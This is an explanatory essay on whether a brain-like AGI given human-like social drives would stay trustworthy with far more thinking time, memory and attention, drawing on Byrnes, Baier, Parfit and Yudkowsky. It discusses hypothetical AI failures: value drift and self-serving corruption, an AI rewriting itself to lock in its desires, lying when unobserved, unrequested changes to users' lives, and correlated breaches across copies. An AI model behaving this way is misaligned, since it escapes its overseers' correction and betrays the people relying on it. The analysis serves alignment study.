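# Would a trustworthy brain-like AI stay trustworthy with far more time, memory and attention?

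## Brain-like AI and the three enlargements

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as adult humans can. It would learn, and acquire its motives, by the same broad principles as the human brain. The fullest account of the idea comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies how people could build such a machine without disaster. He proposes, among other things, giving it some of the innate social drives that lead people to be kind, honest and considerate. Even if that made the AI behave as well as a decent person, its hardware could give it far more thinking time than a human lifetime allows, and perhaps a far larger working memory and a far longer attention span. Whether it would stay decent after those changes is an open question.

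Byrnes does not urge anyone to build brain-like AGI. He compares his work to earthquake safety, where people prepare for something they don't want to happen. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later. He doesn't count today's language models as brain-like, because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation learning of a kind unlike anything in biology.

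### Two subsystems and a reward function

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series first published in 2022 and revised since, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala, the cerebellum and a few other areas. Like a new flash drive, it contains nothing useful at first, and its contents come from experience. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch in this way. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, holds what the genome specifies in advance. This includes which muscles to contract, and in what order, in order to vomit. It also includes the innate drives, the built-in signals that make food good to a hungry animal and pain bad. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite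 and the sense of fairness to such drives.

Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, to disagree strongly with this division, because they think the cortex comes with specialised modules already in place. He counts computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly on his side. If evolved modules in the cortex produce part of human decency, an AI designer who copied only the drives of the Steering Subsystem would leave that part out.

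The arrangement is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a number that scores each result, and shifts towards whatever scores well. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function. A chess program can become very good at winning or very good at losing, depending on which one the reward function scores highly. The brain's version is "model-based", which means the learner also builds a predictive model of the world and plans with it, so someone who dislikes being cold can decide against jumping in a lake without trying it first.

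A person's reward function consists of innate drives, which evolved. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the reward function in what Byrnes calls the "reward function slot" of the source code, and could put anything there. He argues that every human desire, including the high-minded ones, comes directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start pursuing justice. That seems right, but it doesn't show programmers how to choose a reward function that would make a machine kind, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to do that yet. Designers also can't count on a competent machine being kind, since high-functioning sociopaths start companies and do science with the same general abilities as everyone else.

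Developers typically train an AI model and then release it with its parameters fixed. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep learning throughout its working life, as people do, which he calls continual learning, and he expects its desires to keep changing too. Programmers could choose its early training but not the world it met afterwards. He compares them to parents whose grown children move to a distant city and find that different habits suit them better. As a first approximation, he would ignore the early training, because given long enough, the AGI will settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting best fit its drives and surroundings. He qualifies this because time is finite and an AGI might do something irreversible early on, such as rewriting itself to lock in the desires it had at that stage.

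### How an innate drive becomes a value

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines three terms for explaining how a crude signal from the brainstem could become a moral value. A reward is a passing signal inside the brain. Eating cheese while hungry will probably produce several rewards in a mouse's brain, but the cheese itself is not a reward. An innate drive is a circuit that causes rewards. A desire is learned. It is a concept that was active just before a reward arrived and that now seems good as an end in itself.

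Suppose a six-year-old girl shows a drawing to a friend, who looks up at her and grins. The girl's Steering Subsystem has its own sensory inputs, including a built-in face detector, and uses predictors already trained by her experience. With these, it can register that a person is present, counts as a friend, feels good and is paying attention to the girl, even though it has no concept of drawings or friendship. This triggers a reward, and the Learning Subsystem credits it to what the girl was thinking just beforehand, which was showing the drawing and having her friend like it. The next time she thinks of showing someone a drawing, the thought itself is somewhat appealing.

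So far she only wants a smile. This can become something more like a value because, in human brains, the reward can arrive when nobody else is there. Byrnes explains this with a spider. The genome can specify a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for the knowledge that one is hidden nearby. If only the visible spider caused a negative reward, the learner would soon discover that it could stop the reward by closing its eyes. Brains avoid this because the reward signal itself generalises. The thought of a hidden spider overlaps enough with the sight of one to set off the same reaction. Similarly, the girl can picture her friend's face while drawing alone at home and get a weaker version of the original reward.

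Suppose that, a few years later, the friend despises liars. The girl now likes to imagine her friend seeing her as honest, and dislikes imagining being caught in a lie. Byrnes suspects that people picture themselves through others' eyes like this all day long, perhaps 10,000 times (the number is a guess), and that pride is the pleasant version of this. Honesty has become part of the girl's self-image. She wants to be honest even when her friend isn't around, and she wants to be the sort of person who wants that. But the value still depends on reward. On Byrnes's account, a desire persists only while it captures a real pattern in the reward function, and the brain promptly unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

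Byrnes calls the signal in this story Approval Reward. It is positive when a friend or someone the girl admires feels good while thinking about her or what she is doing, and negative when that person feels bad. Sympathy Reward comes from the same proposed circuit when the other person is not thinking about her. If her friend trips and skins a knee, the girl feels bad, then feels better once her friend stops crying. Belief alone can also trigger Sympathy Reward, so news that a distant friend is ill will set it off. Byrnes warns against taking the word "sympathy" too literally, because the discomfort also goes away if the girl leaves and thinks about something else.

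The circuit also has a friend-or-enemy setting, and switching it to "enemy" reverses both signals. An enemy's pain then feels good (Byrnes calls this Schadenfreude Reward), and so does provoking the enemy (Provocation Reward). All of this is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the neuron groups that would carry this setting.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI with only one of the two friendly signals, Sympathy Reward, would care about how much pleasure people feel and nothing else, and might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward counters this through pride, respect for what other people want, and internalized social norms. He finds its effects harder to reason about than those of Sympathy Reward, and the combined effects of the two harder still.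 He also thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk comes down to Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he writes that a major school of thought on AI alignment tacitly assumes that powerful AIs will lack it, whereas ordinary people can hardly picture a mind without it.

### Controlled goals or edited instincts

Byrnes sees two broad ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. On what he calls the controlled-AGI path, the designers decide what the machine should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects or do whatever its user asks. They then use the reward function, inspection of the machine's internals and any other available tool to make it want that. On the social-instinct path, they work out how human social drives function, install an edited set in the machine and give it suitable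 early experience, leaving it to develop its own particular goals, as a child does while growing up.

Byrnes thinks the circuit behind schadenfreude and picking fights can be separated from the one behind compassion for friends, so designers could turn the first down, possibly to zero, and turn compassion up, possibly beyond the human range. An easy way to turn the first down would be to fix the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". He expects side effects, because the proposed circuit works by briefly simulating what another person feels, and a machine that had never had some major human emotion might be bad at simulating it in others. So he suspects, with some regret, that an AI might need a little spite, at a very low level or only during training.

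He has argued for years that researchers should pursue both paths, and designers could also combine them. In the 2026 notes, he is much more pessimistic about direct control.

Enlargement is a problem for both kinds of AGI, but more so for the social-instinct kind. If the designers of a controlled AGI trust it, they do so because they believe they know its goals. More time to think could still shift those goals through continual learning, and the designers would have to keep re-examining a world-model with perhaps millions of unlabelled concepts, but they would at least have a stated target to check it against. Trust in a social-instinct AGI depends on the process that produced its goals. The best evidence that this process can produce decent adults is the many decent humans it has produced, all of whom had human lifespans, could think about only a few things at once, and sometimes forgot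 what they were thinking about.

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes argues that we shouldn't assume human social instincts would produce the same behaviour in an AGI, because those instincts have always come with a human body, culture and speed. Inferring an AGI's behaviour directly from human behaviour would require the AGI to be within the human range in every respect, and he is nearly certain that no AGI with social instincts will be. Such an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and researchers are unlikely to work out the relevant brain circuits completely. He suggests they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

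### Ten times the neurons

Byrnes expects such a machine to fall outside the human range in intelligence, among other respects. His example is an AGI with ten times more virtual neurons than could fit in a human brain. He says he doesn't know whether more intelligence, in whatever form, would systematically change the machine's motives.

Byrnes sees no obvious correlation between intelligence and good aims in people. Emmy Noether, the mathematician who connected the symmetries of physical laws with conserved quantities such as energy, was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, a good person. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for racist eugenics, was also brilliant, but Byrnes has a very low opinion of him. Byrnes doesn't claim that two examples settle the question, and he says there are many confounders. He would hesitate to extrapolate even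 a robust relationship among humans, or a robust absence of one, far outside the normal range.

The comparison also deserves little weight because Noether and Shockley were different people, with different temperaments and upbringings. Comparing them could at best show whether clever people tend to be good. The question about the AGI is whether a single mind, already decent, would stay decent after gaining more time, memory and attention. Human history has no clean case of that. Nobody ends up with ten times the neurons, and people who gain knowledge and skill over a lifetime also age, change jobs and have children.

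### Subjective time, working memory and attention span

We also can't tell from a neuron count what the mind has gained. Extra neurons might bring a richer model of the world, faster learning, better recall, or something nobody has thought of. Three changes are definite enough to reason about one at a time: more subjective time, more working memory and a longer attention span. Each counts as an enlargement if it leaves the AI's innate drives unchanged. Without that condition the question would be too easy, because an AI might behave differently just because its programmers had also rewritten its reward function.

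Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind does, whatever the calendar shows. Byrnes estimates how much of it a machine could have as follows. A chip running at 2 GHz switches every half a nanosecond. Most neuron operations, on what he calls a low-confidence impression, have a time accuracy of perhaps 5 milliseconds, which is ten million times longer. Now suppose programmers are 10,000 times worse than the brain at spreading the work across many parts that run at once. That still leaves a large speed-up:

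10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

1 week × 1,000 = 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years

Byrnes rounds this to 20 years of life experience in a one-week calculation. He adds that the actual speed-up could be much lower, or even higher. The conclusion is quite sensitive to that, as the calendar time for a given amount of thinking shows:

| Speed relative to a human | 20 subjective years | 80 subjective years | 1,000 subjective years |
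|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 8 years | 100 years |
| 100 times | about 10 weeks | about 10 months | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | about 1 week | about 1 month | 1 year |

An AI running at 1,000 times human speed could do a thousand years of human thinking between annual reviews. The same thinking would take a century at ten times human speed, so its makers would all die before it finished.

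An AI running at 1,000 times human speed would also wait nearly three subjective hours for a person who takes ten seconds to reply. Byrnes sees this as a problem for training. If an AI needed thousands of hours of live conversation with people, those hours would take up most of the schedule, and a team that skipped them would get ahead. He wonders whether the AI could learn mostly from sped-up video instead. Another option is to run ten copies in parallel, have each talk to a different person for an hour, and then merge what they learned. He thinks this might teach the AI nearly as much as ten conversations in a row, especially if the topics differed. Reflection is probably harder to divide up, because each step in a long train of thought depends on the one before, so a thousand subjective years means a thousand years in sequence in one continuing mind.

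Working memory is what a mind can keep active at one moment to compare and combine, and it is much smaller than long-term memory, which holds everything a person has learned. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the human limit at about seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four, for tasks that keep people from rehearsing or grouping the items. Each item is a "chunk", meaning anything a person handles as a single thing, so a familiar phone number may count as one chunk and an unfamiliar one as several. *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) proposes how a machine might have such a store, using a model in which persistent neural activity keeps several representations active together. It leaves open what a mind would do with a hundred times the human capacity.

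Notes and computers do not remove the limit on how much people can hold in mind at once, because a person can write down forty considerations but still has to recall them a few at a time. An enlarged AI might hold all forty together. More time alone would not make this possible, since a mind with room for only four items could review the forty for a thousand years and never consider them all at once.

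Attention span is how long a mind can stay with one matter before something else displaces it. It has no agreed unit comparable to Cowan's four chunks. Its limits in humans include boredom, hunger, other people and the need to sleep. An AI might have none of these limits, and could then stay with one problem for what would be, to it, a decade.

Attention is the hardest of the three enlargements to separate from the innate drives. Byrnes lists curiosity as one of these drives, and where a person's attention goes depends partly on how rewarding it is to keep looking. Sympathy Reward fires only when the other person is in mind, and people often look away from suffering because looking hurts. The simplest way to lengthen an AI's attention span might be to weaken its boredom or strengthen its curiosity. Either change would alter the reward function, so any difference in the AI's behavior could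 be due to the altered drives rather than the longer attention span.

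## What it means to remain trustworthy

Even if giving an AI far more time, memory and attention left its innate drives unchanged, people could still disagree about whether it had stayed trustworthy, because "trustworthy" can mean several things. It can mean that the AI still has good motives, that it behaves well in the situations it meets, or that people still have good grounds for relying on it. These mostly go together in a decent person with an ordinary life, so people don't have to choose which one they mean.

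### Motives, conduct and grounds for reliance

Philosophers treat trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says that trustworthy people must at least be competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters why they are willing. On "risk-assessment" views, all that matters is how likely the willingness is to exist and to last. Russell Hardin requires a particular motive: the person looks after your interests because they want to keep up the relationship with you. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He is reliable, but the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Katherine Hawley doesn't require a particular motive and thinks it is enough that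 someone has a commitment and behaves accordingly.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier separates trust from mere reliance by what people depend on. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they depended on his habits and not on his good will. Shoppers can also rely on fear of the security guards to deter a poisoner without trusting the poisoner. On Baier's account, to trust someone is to depend on their good will while leaving them able to do harm.

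This matters for enlargement because some of the things people rely on are more fragile than others. A mind with far more time could outgrow its habits or find a way around whatever it feared. Good will might last longer, though that needs a separate argument.

Good will isn't enough either. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has taken charge of something the parents didn't entrust to him. An AI with a thousand years to think about its users' lives would probably find many things in them to improve. If it made those changes without being asked, it could become untrustworthy even if it kept every kind motive it started with.

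People usually trust someone with a particular thing, not with everything. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper on what to expect from AGI, considers a universally trustworthy AGI as unrealistic as a universally trustworthy human. That seems right, so the question of whether the AI would stay trustworthy is incomplete without saying who would be trusting it, and with what.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "justified" when the evidence for it is good, and "well-grounded" when the other party is trustworthy. An AI could remain just as trustworthy after being given far more time, memory and attention, while people lost their justification for trusting it because they had only seen how it behaved before the change. The encyclopedia observes that people tend to ask whether they ought to trust when a situation is new to them, and gives immigrants and travellers as examples.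 Anyone dealing with a newly enlarged AI would be in a similar position.

### Growth, drift, corruption and exposure

If the AI does start to behave differently, there are at least four explanations, and they call for different responses.

An AI whose values have changed may have undergone an endorsed change, which its earlier self would accept if shown how it came about, or value drift, a gradual change in what it wants that its earlier self would not have endorsed. *Value drift*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the term more loosely to include the effects of experience and personal growth. Drift in that sense happens to nearly everybody and is not a problem.

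A scenario on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, includes both kinds of change in one system. Developers give an AI called Agent-0 a long-term memory so that it can work on research for months. Sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times it notices that its attitude to something, such as democracy, has changed, and it isn't sure why. The deliberate revisions look more like endorsed change and the unexplained ones more like drift, but this is only a rough guide. People often forget what convinced them of something sensible, and they can also reason their way deliberately to views their younger selves would have rejected.

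Self-serving corruption happens when a mind adopts new values, or allows exceptions to its old ones, because doing so brings it more power, comfort or admiration. One test is whether the same arguments would have convinced it if the conclusion had been against its interests. Gradual corruption is also a form of drift, since the earlier self would normally reject the change. It deserves its own name because its direction is predictable, while other drift could go in any direction, including towards too much self-sacrifice.

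In cases of exposure, bad conduct appears because circumstances have changed, while the agent's values and motives have stayed the same. In Baier's example, a husband entrusts the care of his children to his wife, who shares some but not all of his aims. If she broke his trust she would face poverty and lose the children, so she sensibly goes on as a dutiful wife "until her power position alters". Baier doesn't assume that she would be wrong to defy him then. If the husband has been keeping her in line with threats, Baier thinks something is rotten in the arrangement itself.

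Baier's test for such arrangements is whether they would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. Reliance on someone's love or their pride in doing a job well usually would, while reliance on their fear or ignorance usually wouldn't. If people are counting on an AI not to realise that it could get away with lying, they don't have much reason to trust it, and giving it more time to think is likely to reveal that.

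Only some of these would make a mind malign, in the sense of wanting to harm others or being ready to harm them for its own benefit. Corruption does, at least in part. Exposure leaves a mind no worse than it was, but may reveal existing malice or just a weakness, like that of a kind person who turns cruel after three nights without sleep. Drift and endorsed change make a mind malign only if its new values are cruel or selfish. A mind with different values can still be unsafe without being malign. One that had come to love silence above everything wouldn't hate anybody, but with enough power it could leave very little room for people.

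Betraying people similarly differs from letting them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier allowed for both, and that most later philosophers ignored the distinction. An official who sells out the public has betrayed it. A mind that drifts without noticing, and then fails to do what people were counting on, may only have let them down, though the distinction won't comfort them much.

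The line between drift and exposure can also be blurry. A comment on *Value drift threat models*, another LessWrong post, describes drift as what happens when a mind extends its values to strange situations on some basis that its current values don't endorse. On this view, a rapid and permanent change of surroundings is enough to cause drift, even if nobody alters the mind. A decent villager, for example, may never have had to ask how much she owes to people living ten centuries from now. When she finally has to decide, she has no existing answer to reveal. Exposure presupposes a settled motive that a situation then reveals, and for sufficiently strange situations there may not be one.

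### The teenager, the convert and the official

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car even though they half expect him to abuse their trust, because they hope that being trusted will make him more responsible. Suppose it works, and at 35 he is a careful driver who goes to bed at ten. Most people would say he grew up, even though at 16 he would have found this man unbearable, and might still have done so after seeing how he changed.

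The definition of endorsed change still works here if "shown how it came about" means that the boy must understand what he sees. But he might need the twenty years of experience to understand it, and by then he would be the man of 35. It isn't obvious how to give an earlier self enough understanding to judge fairly without turning it into the later self.

Suppose a woman leaves her family's church for another faith after years of reading. Her earlier self would hate the conclusion but might admit that each step was honest, in which case she would have endorsed the change without welcoming it. If she had joined because a sect cut her off from her friends and kept her short of sleep, her earlier self would not endorse the change. Her old congregation can't tell which of these happened just from what she now believes.

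They can still trust her with most things. She should probably stop being treasurer of the old church's missionary fund, but there is no reason to think she will stop paying her debts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai on the related case of losing one's faith. Dai considers this a fairly mild change because the new worldview still includes the self and other people. A thousand years of thought might change a worldview more than that.

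The everyday case that is hardest to diagnose is an official who approves building permits for thirty years without taking a bribe, then takes one. Perhaps she would have taken one in her first year if anyone had offered it when the auditors weren't looking, which would be exposure. Or perhaps she slowly came to feel that the city owed her something, which would be corruption. The bribe looks the same either way. Stricter audits might be enough to restore her good conduct if she had always been tempted, but they would do less to change her motives if she had come to feel entitled to the money.

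Long service doesn't always end like this. In a dialogue Byrnes wrote with himself, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power in Singapore for thirty years and, the optimist says, "stayed pretty sane and humble". Others would judge Lee more harshly. Even if the optimist is right, Lee is only one example, and he had only a human's time, memory and attention. How power affects conduct is a large, separate question.

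### Parfit's nobleman

People sometimes foresee that their ideals may change. Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age his ideals do fade, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

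Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that she is still bound to the young man and that her husband can't release her. He favours the view that a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be strong or weak. When they become weak enough, it may be more accurate to speak of a later self, much as a historian divides Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

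He contrasts this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, whatever he says later. The friend can ignore the smoker's begging because addiction clouds his judgement. Nothing has clouded the husband's judgement, so his wife can't dismiss his request for that reason.

When Parfit retold the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the young man called the husband he would become his "corrupted later self". That is the young man's opinion, and the story doesn't explain why the ideals faded. If the husband came to like the idea of being rich, "corrupted" is fair. If he studied farming for twenty years and concluded that the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders, his younger self might have accepted the change. He might also have got tired of politics, which would be drift. In all three cases, he would make the same request of his wife.

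In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that Parfit's account undermines itself. If nobody can bind another self by a promise, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has also changed in twenty years, so her promise may have lapsed. The husband still has many of his old memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to the whole man, so he should keep at least some right to release her from it. Beck concludes that, in Parfit's world, nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise.

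This is already awkward for people, and it would be much worse for a fast AI. At 1,000 times human speed, an AI that made a promise on Monday could change as much by the next Monday as the husband has since he was a young socialist, while the person it made the promise to would be only a week older. If the duty to keep a promise weakened along with the psychological connections, accepting one from such a mind would be pointless. The people it deals with would have good reason to hold it to its commitments, however many selves it had been through.

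### A mind that appals its earlier self

Suppose a mind starts out as a decent person, thinks for 1,000 years and reaches conclusions that would appal the person it began as. That reaction is some evidence that things have gone wrong, but not very strong evidence, since a devout eleventh-century European would probably have been appalled by religious toleration.

The later self's approval is even weaker evidence, because a corrupt mind approves of its own values just as a wise one does. The later self can offer an explanation, since only it has been through all the reasoning. Outsiders probably couldn't follow a thousand years of that reasoning, but they can observe how the mind treats them, and they are the ones who will suffer if it has gone bad.

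Each party therefore has grounds to decide a different part of the case. By definition, the earlier self decides whether the change was endorsed. We can only imagine asking a person's earlier self, but a developer could save a copy of an AI before enlarging it, then show that copy the record and ask whether it endorses the change. The teenager's problem applies more literally here, because a copy that studied a thousand years of reasoning closely enough to judge it might be persuaded or drift in the process. The copy could read a summary more quickly, but the later self might have to write it.

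Whether the mind has become malign depends on what it now wants and what it is prepared to do to others, so its own verdict can't settle the question. People can stop relying on it once they no longer have good evidence that it is trustworthy, without having to prove that it has become worse.

Letting the earlier self veto every change would avoid some of these disputes but would also rule out moral growth. Byrnes calls this the "value drift dilemma". Without locking in some values, nobody can work out what the AI will eventually want, but the AI can't improve on any values that are locked in. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

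### One breach in 10,000 years

Trust can also fail without any change in values. Suppose a decent mind has a small, constant chance of committing a grave breach of trust, averaging one breach per 10,000 subjective years. The number is illustrative, as nobody has measured such a rate for people or machines.

This flaw would be almost invisible in humans. A person with it would have about a 0.8% chance of committing a breach in 80 years. In a group of 100 such people, there would be a 45% chance that none of them had committed one by age 80.

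At 1,000 times human speed, the same mind gets through 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year. The expected number of breaches per calendar year is then:

1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1

For a constant rate, the chance of at least one breach is 1 minus e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus that number:

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

With 100 copies that fail independently of each other, the expected number of breaches rises to 10:

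1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

So at least one copy will almost certainly commit a breach within a year, even though each copy is exactly as decent as the original person, who would probably never have committed one in their lifetime.

The chance might not stay constant. It could fall if the mind learned from its near misses, or rise if small lapses made larger ones easier. For a single mind at 1,000 times human speed, starting from the same rate, the chance of at least one breach would be:

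| Rate of breaches | Within 1 calendar year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 1,000 subjective years | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Stays constant | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Doubles every 1,000 subjective years | 13% | 99% | Almost 100% |

These are hard to tell apart after one year, although they diverge widely later. If the rate of breaches falls fast enough, the mind may well never commit one, however long it runs.

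Subjective time may also be the wrong thing to count, since a mind working alone on a proof for a subjective century has few chances to betray anyone. If breaches arise only in dealings with people, and these happen at human speed, the chance of a breach could drop to about 0.01% per calendar year, the same as for a human with this flaw. An AI that dealt with thousands of people at once would lose that advantage.

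The figure for 100 copies depends heavily on the copies failing independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same mind. If they share a weakness and all meet the situation that triggers it at the same time, they will fail together. In the extreme case, where they always fail together, the chance of any breach in a year falls back to 9.5%, but all 100 copies commit it at once. The average is ten breaches per year either way. A joint failure also leaves no sound copy to notice and raise the alarm, as the others might if one copy failed alone.

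## The argument that good values survive enlargement

A constant chance of a breach presupposes that a mind's motives stay much the same however long it runs. There is a fairly simple argument that they would, or at least that they wouldn't get worse:

1. At human scale, the AI's motives are good in the way a decent person's are.
2. Those motives come from its innate drives and its experience, which enlargement leaves alone.
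3. More time, memory and attention add only information and means.
4. Good motives with better means produce conduct that is at least as good.

"Human scale" is the range of lifespan, memory, attention and power that people have had. If the premises are true, a decent AI will behave at least as well after enlargement as before. Anyone who has known a kind and sensible person will probably find this plausible, because it is hard to imagine her turning cruel just because she could remember more. But all four premises need qualifying, some of them seriously.

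### A decent AI at human scale

The case for building human-like AI usually starts from our familiarity with human minds. David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued in 2017 for "neuromorphic" AGI, which imitates the essential computations of the brain. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they reasoned that people already know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training.

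In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk later proposed building an AGI that is brain-like throughout and raising it much like a child, in a caring environment. He calls this a "devil you know" strategy. He doesn't claim that anyone could predict the machine's adult goals, any more than parents can predict their children's. At most, he hopes that one of its lasting goals would be to preserve humanity as its creator and the source of its culture.

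Byrnes finds the 2017 paper generally reasonable and agrees that the first step is to work out how human social instincts function. A loving home can't replace those instincts. He points out that people sometimes raise a wolf or chimpanzee from birth with all the affection they would give a child, and that these stories often end with somebody losing a limb.

A reader who replied to Jilk worried instead that small errors might sharply reduce safety. An AI could be very close to a human mind, compared with all possible minds, and still resemble somebody with severe paranoia. It would then produce conspiracy theories millions of times faster than any human. A laboratory can get rid of one deluded researcher because the others are sane, but that doesn't help if the AI is doing most of the research.

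The question about enlargement assumes that designers have avoided all this, since it starts with an AI that behaves as well as a decent person. People's reasons for believing the AI is decent still matter, because some will survive enlargement better than others.

Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of argument that an AI with human social instincts would do what people want. The first, which he calls easy and reliable, is that the AI lies within the human range in every respect, so whatever we observe in humans applies to it too. The second, which he calls hard and fraught, requires a theory of exactly how innate social instincts combine with life experience to form moral intuitions. Designers would use the theory to work out which instincts and experiences produce the character they want. He says the theory would take a textbook that nobody has written. Inspecting the AI's internals and testing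 it in a closed environment could add evidence, but he doubts they would be enough on their own.

### An exact copy of a trusted person

The clearest case for the easy argument is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. Suppose somebody could, and emulated Ruth, a retired nurse whose neighbours have trusted her with their house keys for forty years. The emulation has a simulated body and a familiar simulated house, and it runs at the speed of an ordinary human brain.

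On the first morning, the easy argument is about as strong as it can be, because the neighbours have the same reasons to trust the copy as they had to trust Ruth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "predictability through inheritance", and thinks a copy might keep some of its template's motives even after people enhanced it to superintelligence. He cautions that uploading, running or enhancing the copy could easily corrupt those motives.

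The developers then give Ruth more time. After thirty subjective years she is perhaps a hundred, which is old but not unheard of. After a hundred years she is older than anyone has ever been. If they also double her working memory, she leaves the human range immediately. The easy argument then no longer gives her neighbours a reason to trust her, although they have no new evidence against her and she may be as kind as ever.

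Evidence from human lives becomes less relevant gradually as lifespans get longer. We can presumably infer something about a 125-year-old from what we know about people aged 120, but we can infer much less about a 1,000-year-old.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* cites Eth's 2017 suggestion that emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral. The review objects that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its environment and abilities would be rather different. It adds that a neuromorphic AGI may be even less safe, since it could lack safeguards that an exact copy would keep. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects emulations to share some problems with other human-like AIs, particularly when they have far more power than the people around them or invent technology that changes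 their circumstances. He thinks it would be hard even to get them running without dangerous long-term changes in personality.

The hard argument is also difficult to make for an emulation, because copying Ruth's brain doesn't require anybody to know why she gives the keys back. An AI built from an edited set of drives would be less like any human at first, but its designers would have had to understand those drives, and could perhaps predict how they would affect its behavior in unfamiliar conditions. So the emulation of Ruth is probably the better choice for a small enlargement, but the designed AI might be better for a very large one if the theory behind it were good enough, and no such theory exists at present.

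### The same drives in a different brain

By definition, enlargement doesn't change the AI's innate drives. But it does add to the AI's experience, because a thousand years of thinking is itself a great deal of experience. A more plausible premise, limited to past experience, is that enlargement doesn't undo the upbringing that helped make the AI decent.

According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a core claim of Byrnes's approach is that an adult's Learning Subsystem is far too complex to understand directly. Designers would therefore concentrate on the simpler Steering Subsystem, which contains the drives and which they could hope to understand. Enlargement mainly affects the Learning Subsystem, and a drive can stay exactly the same while its effects change.

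Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a general argument of this kind in a 2009 essay on why growing up is hard. By growing up he meant becoming much more intelligent than any human. He argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they were at the time. If somebody enlarges one part, the others have to work in conditions they didn't evolve for, and they may work badly. A second change takes the brain further from the conditions it evolved in, and by the sixth it may have no robustness left.

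Yudkowsky's example is Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of unfamiliar adults. They may never learn basic arithmetic, but they often speak early and have large vocabularies. The back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while their frontal lobes are spared. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose work Yudkowsky relies on, thinks that signals from the frontal areas, including some social emotions, dominate more than they should. Yudkowsky suggests this happens because the shrunken areas send weaker signals. If that is right, changing the proportions of a brain can change how a person treats strangers.

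It isn't a clean test of enlargement, because the missing genes might also alter innate drives. Practice could explain some of the verbal skill, since children do more of what they can do, but it would hardly explain the missing fear. The result is also an excess of friendliness, which is not what most people worry about in an AI.

Yudkowsky also worries about madness. A slight imbalance in brain chemistry can apparently cause psychosis, and he warns that some kinds of insanity might take a long time to show. A person whose goals shifted gradually might not notice. *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), an essay on human enhancement, likewise starts from how complex and poorly understood the brain is.

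One test that Yudkowsky takes from Bostrom is whether an enhancement could easily have occurred as a natural mutation. If it could, and has no drawbacks, we would expect people to have it already. Often there is a good reason they don't, such as that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal or that our ancestors had to find enough food to fuel their brains. An AI has neither problem, so evolution's failure to give people a larger working memory is only weak evidence that a larger one would be harmful for an AI. Designers can also change several parts at once to keep them in balance.

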